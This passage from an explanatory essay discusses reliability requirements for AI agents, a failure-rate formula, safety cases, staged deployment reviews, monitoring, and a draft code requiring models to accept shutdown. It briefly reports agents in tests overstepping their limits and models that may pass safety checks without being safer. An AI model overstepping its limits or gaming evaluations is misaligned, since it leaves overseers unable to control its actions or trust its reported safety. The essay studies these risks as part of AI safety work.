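Monitoring AI agents has firmer support, because nine people rated it and largely agreed. Respondents thought it would benefit greatly from more funding, but worried that the same tools could help governments watch people. They wanted funders to support monitoring outside direct government control. Most other areas near the top of the ranking involve testing for dangerous abilities. O'Brien and colleagues point out that developers may want to understate such abilities to satisfy regulators, so outside funding is less likely to duplicate work that companies would do anyway.

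### Requirements that rise with autonomy

Even commercially useful reliability work can reduce risk if something stops people from using all the added reliability to delegate more. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. They suggest that organisations set minimum consistency and safety scores that an agent must reach before it moves from a trial to real use.

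The rule for harm that multiplies tasks, failure rate, share of failures not caught and severity can produce such a requirement. Rearranged, it gives

highest acceptable failure rate = acceptable harm ÷ (tasks × share not caught × severity).

Suppose that a company will accept an average loss of $1,000 a month.

| Tasks per month | Share of failures not caught | Cost of an uncaught failure | Highest acceptable failure rate |
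|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | $100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 100% | $100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | $100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | $10,000 | 0.001% |

Removing the reviewer makes the requirement ten times stricter, and giving the agent more tasks or more dangerous ones makes it stricter still. An agent that improved tenfold could therefore take on ten times as many tasks, but not if those tasks were also ten times as dangerous.

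A company that always delegated up to the limit would never get safer, because its expected losses would stay at $1,000. For reliability to reduce total harm, the acceptable loss has to fall as agents improve. The formula also doesn't work for catastrophes, because people can't agree on an acceptable number of them and testers can't run enough trials to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion.

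In situations like this, where a test score isn't enough, developers can use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour.

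By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to use by its staff, and again before release. The main safeguard changes at each stage. Researchers first contain the model in an isolated environment, then the company tests the model's alignment and monitors it closely while staff use it, and finally the company adds protection against misuse by the public. This follows the principle that the evidence for a model's safety should grow as its exposure does. However, OpenAI is reviewing its own product, and METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in its monitoring that it had missed.

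In September, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide how its models behave from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft bans certain actions, and Microsoft asked the public to comment on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

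This last rule makes an agent less reliable at finishing tasks but more reliable at staying within its limits. Pan and colleagues similarly count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and stops or asks a person. The agent may not have to give up many tasks, since the agents in Zhang and colleagues' tests often overstepped their limits even though they could always have finished the job within them. But a customer who compares products by how many tasks they finish would count every refusal against Microsoft. Microsoft also hadn't used the draft in training, and Anthropic's experience suggests that a model trained on such rules may follow them only in situations like those in its training.

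### When passing a test becomes a reason to deploy

Requirements can backfire if people treat them as sufficient. Rabanser and colleagues warn that someone could use their measurements to justify deploying an agent prematurely, and that a developer could raise its scores without fixing the underlying failures. An organisation that kept a person in charge out of caution when it had no test may feel entitled to remove that person once its agent passes one.

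Hendrycks and Mazeika considered a similar objection in 2022, that safety work would create a false sense of security and bring deployment forward. They replied that many companies didn't yet have credible safety efforts, but that people should guard against the problem in future. That reply is weaker now that leading companies have safety teams and formal requirements. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September under its requirements, but had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November. The value of that delay depends on whether the later model was safer or only better at passing the safety checks.

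An unsafe model can also pass a test by luck. If it has a 5% chance of passing each time, and its developer keeps making small changes and retesting without making it any safer, it has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts. Evaluators can make a lucky pass less likely by using new test situations each time, counting failed attempts and requiring stronger evidence after each one. They can also approve an agent only for particular tasks, with particular permissions, so that a pass allows a company to delegate a specific job but isn't a general reason to trust the agent. They can withdraw the approval when the developer changes the model.
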